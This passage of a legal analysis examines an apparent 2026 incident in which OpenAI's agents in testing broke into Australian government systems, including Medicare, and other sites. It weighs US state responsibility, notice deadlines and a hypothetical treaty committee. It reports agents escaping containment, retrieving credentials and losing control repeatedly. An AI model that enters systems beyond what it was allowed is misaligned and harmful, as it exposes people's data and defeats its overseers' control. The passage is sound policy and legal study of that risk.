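OpenAI's models also collected data from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Some of this may not have been an intrusion, since the institute's data appears to have been public and it is unclear how much of the Victorian data should have been accessible. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data from at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents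 by Australian inquiry* (2026).

*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) counts 84 days from the entry to the warning, 54 before OpenAI noticed and another 30 before it told the Australian government. That count mixes two time zones. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November put the entry at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, and OpenAI's warning email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The gap is 83 days whether both dates are Australian or both are American. A treaty that sets a deadline in days should specify a time zone.

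OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

The email was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in the meantime.

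OpenAI apologised in that statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and again before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had delayed giving notice because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Kwon promised immediate notice in future and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The company also pledged money for Australian cyber defences (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*).

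Albanese revealed the breach at the UN General Assembly on 23 September and criticised the late warning. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI constructive and open after the apology. His government set up a task force, is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, and is examining whether the breach violated Australian law. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) describes calls for a prosecution.

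By early December the US government had apparently announced no inquiry into the Medicare breach and had not publicly replied to Australia. California sued OpenAI in November over a different incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI missed warnings and lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

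### Does the United States owe Australia anything today?

The intrusion is almost certainly not attributable to the United States. OpenAI accepts that the model was its own, but there is no sign that US officials instructed or controlled it. Cory Alpert, a researcher and former Biden White House official, notes in the Lowy Institute article *Hostile acts without intent* that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. The task, a question about skin medicines in Victoria, does not look like intelligence work. No American official has adopted the act since.

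Even if the act were attributable, Australia would need to show that it broke a rule, most likely the duty to respect another state's sovereignty. Van Benthem's post on EJIL: Talk! cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, under which a state can breach this duty by infringing another state's territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. The agent wrote files to a government server, but there is no public sign that the portal stopped working, and the manual's experts could not agree on whether an intrusion that causes neither damage nor loss of function violates sovereignty. Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Even if an American intelligence agency had carried out the intrusion, Australia would have had an arguable case but not a clear one.

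Australia's other option is to argue that the United States failed to prevent the company's conduct. That argument depends first on what American officials knew or could have known.

#### What Washington knew

No public evidence shows that any federal official knew of the danger on 18 June. OpenAI's agents had already hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, but the company disclosed neither incident until outside researchers uncovered them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. If they are right, the company had a warning, but this does not show that the government had been warned.

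An inference that the United States knew, like the one drawn about Albania in *Corfu Channel*, would be weak here because the United States did not closely monitor OpenAI's training runs.

The US government had better reason to ask questions after the Hugging Face break-in in July. The FBI had received a report of that attack well before OpenAI noticed that its own agent was responsible, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Once OpenAI had acknowledged its role, federal officials could have asked which other systems its agents had entered. OpenAI began reviewing this itself, which is how it found the Medicare breach. It is not publicly known whether any official asked for the results or learned of the breach before 10 September, and this is the most important gap in the record for any claim against the United States.

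Stone also mentions attempts by OpenAI's agents to get into US government sites. If a federal security team noticed one of these attempts before 18 June, the government may have had its own warning.

#### What Washington could have required

Congress could have required developers to keep models in training off the live internet, monitor the models' activity and report escapes, but it had not done so. The voluntary federal scheme of June 2026 was not designed for a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

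US state law would not have helped Australia much either. *Media Monitor* reports that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably met none of those conditions, so OpenAI probably had no duty under these laws to tell even an American regulator. Criminal law is also hard to apply. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

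None of this excuses the United States if international law already required it to act, but the US government denies that it has a general duty of due diligence for cyber operations. Even the Tallinn Manual, whose experts accepted such a duty, limits it to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state. The loss of some credentials and aggregate statistics is probably not serious enough to meet that threshold.

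The intrusion was long over by the time OpenAI warned Australia, so the United States could no longer stop it. The United States could still have secured OpenAI's logs and checked whether other governments needed a warning. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by early October, apparently on its own initiative.

On the known facts, Australia would probably lose a claim against the United States. Commentators have mostly looked for other remedies. Stone wants companies to have a legal duty of disclosure, partly because they hold nearly all the evidence. Alpert warns that governments can no longer use a company's nationality to predict how its AI will behave, so intrusions may come from allies' systems as well as adversaries'.

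### The same facts before a compliance committee

Suppose that Australia and the United States had both belonged since January 2025 to an AI agreement with two rules:

- Each party must ensure that developers under its jurisdiction contain their models during training and testing.
- If a model enters another party's systems without permission, the developer's home state must report it to that party within 15 days.

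The agreement's compliance committee follows the Montreal Protocol's procedure. The real events and American law stay the same. Holding the law fixed is slightly unfair to the United States, which would probably have changed its laws before ratifying such an agreement.

#### Who files, and with what evidence

Australia's foreign ministry files the case on 1 October 2026. Services Australia can't file it because it isn't a party, and the prime minister's speech at the UN doesn't count as a submission. If the Secretariat takes its full two weeks to forward the papers, the United States has until mid-January to reply.

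Australia submits the server logs, the findings of its cyber intelligence agency, OpenAI's email and public statement, and Kwon's testimony. Only the logs and the agency's findings are independent of OpenAI. Australia asks the committee to find that the United States failed to ensure containment and that the report came late. It does not claim that the United States broke into the portal.

The United States submits the laws in force on 18 June, its correspondence with OpenAI, and the FBI's records of the Hugging Face case. It would probably argue that no official had foreseen such an escape and that a finding against it would punish a company for voluntarily disclosing the escape. The committee should ask it when a federal employee first heard about the Medicare breach.

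OpenAI would supply the logs of the training run, the network rules for its test environment and its internal record of the discovery in August. A named executive would sign an explanation of why the company waited. The committee would also want to know why the first email was wrong about the credentials. It might ask about a meeting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had with Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, before the company notified the government. Marles has said he does not know what Altman knew at the time.

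#### Containment

OpenAI has admitted that its containment failed. Under a duty to ensure, the government's responsibility would then depend on what it had done to make an escape unlikely.

No US federal rule required developers to contain models in internal tests, and no federal agency had a clear power to inspect those tests or stop them. The committee would therefore find that supervision was inadequate even before the Medicare breach. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the intrusion, which would support this finding because it suggests that nobody had required adequate monitoring.

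#### Late notice

The reporting rule does not contain the word "ensure", so it is an obligation of result. It is also badly drafted, because it does not specify when the 15 days begin. We assume for now that OpenAI's email counts as a report by the United States. The dates below are in Australian time.

| The 15 days run from | Starting date | Deadline | Finding on the email of 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
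| The agent's entry | 19 June | 4 July | 68 days late |
| OpenAI's discovery | 12 August | 27 August | 14 days late |
| The end of OpenAI's fact-finding | Not public | Unknown | On time if the fact-finding ended on or after 26 August |
| The US government's first knowledge | Not public | Unknown | On time unless the government knew before 26 August |

If the reporting period starts at the entry, the deadline falls 39 days before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. That rule would push companies to monitor their agents, but it treats slow detection and slow reporting as the same failure. If the period starts when the fact-finding ends, the company can choose its own deadline. The email would have been on time under that rule if OpenAI had still been investigating on 26 August, although Australia had by then gone two months without being told of the entry.

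The United States would argue for the last reading because a government cannot report what it does not know, and it would win based on the public record. But the rule would then reward a government for never asking its developers about escapes.

Counting from the company's discovery seems best. It makes the government answerable for OpenAI's silence, which is harsh, but the government can protect itself by passing a law. If the law required developers to tell a federal agency within three days, for example, the agency would have twelve days left to tell Australia. The committee adopts this reading and finds the report 14 days late.

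Strictly speaking, the United States sent no report. A committee could excuse that where the company has warned the victim directly, but the treaty should state this exception. It should also name a contact point in each country. If a report counted only when it reached the prime minister's office, OpenAI's would have been about 23 days late, and Australia would have been partly to blame for the last nine.

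#### What the committee recommends

The committee asks the United States to adopt binding rules on containment and monitoring within a year, and to give an agency the power to inspect internal tests and halt them. A separate law should require developers to report unauthorised access to other people's systems even if it causes no measurable damage. The law should allow developers to file incomplete reports and require them to make corrections later. OpenAI's first notice was still incomplete even though it came 29 days after the discovery.

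The committee also asks the United States to arrange an independent check of OpenAI's logs that covers what happened to the credentials. Both governments should set up a contact point staffed 24 hours a day.

The committee can welcome OpenAI's promise of immediate notice and its new restrictions on live internet access, but these voluntary steps do not show that the United States is meeting its duty. Suspending American treaty rights would be excessive in a first case with little harm, especially since the company reported the breach itself.

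### Changing one fact at a time

#### The government ordered the test

If a federal agency had instructed OpenAI to run this test with reduced safeguards and a live internet connection, the test would be the conduct of the United States. The break-in would be too, but only if it was incidental to the instructions. A request for public statistics suggests that it was not, while the order to reduce the safeguards suggests that it was.

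The committee would not need to settle this. It would find that the United States fell short on containment because its officials had designed an uncontained test, and the country could no longer blame a gap in its supervision of a private firm. The finding on late notice might be more severe, since officials involved in the test could have learned of the intrusion before OpenAI's review in August.

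Australia would also have a better claim outside the committee, because the act might be attributable.

#### The government had been warned

Suppose a federal agency had received a report about the hijacked German wiki on 1 June and done nothing for 17 days. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, so an official could not easily have dismissed the incident as a minor glitch.

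If officials had ignored a warning that the same company's agents were escaping, the containment finding would rest on that failure as well as on missing laws, and even good legislation would not protect the United States from that finding. If the agency had instead promptly told OpenAI to take its models offline and OpenAI had refused, the agency's response to the warning would count in the government's favour, though the committee would still ask why the agency had no power to enforce its request.

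The real report to the FBI about Hugging Face came in July, too late to prevent the Medicare breach. It could affect only the finding on notice, by showing that the government had reason to look for other victims. If California proves its allegations, the committee should ask which of the 80 or more losses of control happened before 18 June, and whether any public official knew about them.

#### The government had a licensing power and did not use it

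In this version, federal law required a licence before a developer gave an unreleased model internet access, but the agency had never checked whether OpenAI held one. The committee would again find a shortfall on containment, but the cause would be an unwillingness to use legal power rather than a lack of it. Advice on drafting laws would be pointless, so the committee might instead recommend a caution and give the agency three months to inspect every large developer, with suspension of treaty rights to follow if it did not.

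The result would be different if the agency had examined OpenAI's plans carefully, granted a licence on condition that the model stayed isolated, and inspected the test environment. If the model then escaped because of a hidden violation of that condition, the United States would not be in default on containment.

The finding on late notice would stay the same unless the licence also required prompt reports. If it did, and the agency had never enforced that condition with any developer, the committee could add the failure to enforce it to its criticism.

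#### The company concealed the event

OpenAI reported the breach late, but no public evidence shows that it tried to hide the breach from Australia permanently. Suppose instead that managers had ordered staff in August to delete the logs and tell nobody, and that an employee had exposed the cover-up a year later.

Concealment in August could not have caused the escape in June, so the containment finding would not change. The finding on notice would depend even more heavily on the starting date. The report would be almost a year late if the period began with the company's discovery, even though the government had known nothing. If the period began when the government first learned of it from the employee, the report could be on time, provided officials told Australia within 15 days.

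A committee that used the earlier date should record that OpenAI had deceived the government. It should recommend no penalty for the delay if American law had required OpenAI to report the intrusion and officials had enforced that law properly. But OpenAI probably had no duty under American law to report it, so the committee could not be so lenient. If the treaty also placed duties directly on developers, the committee could find OpenAI in breach for hiding the intrusion and the United States in breach for having no law against hiding it.
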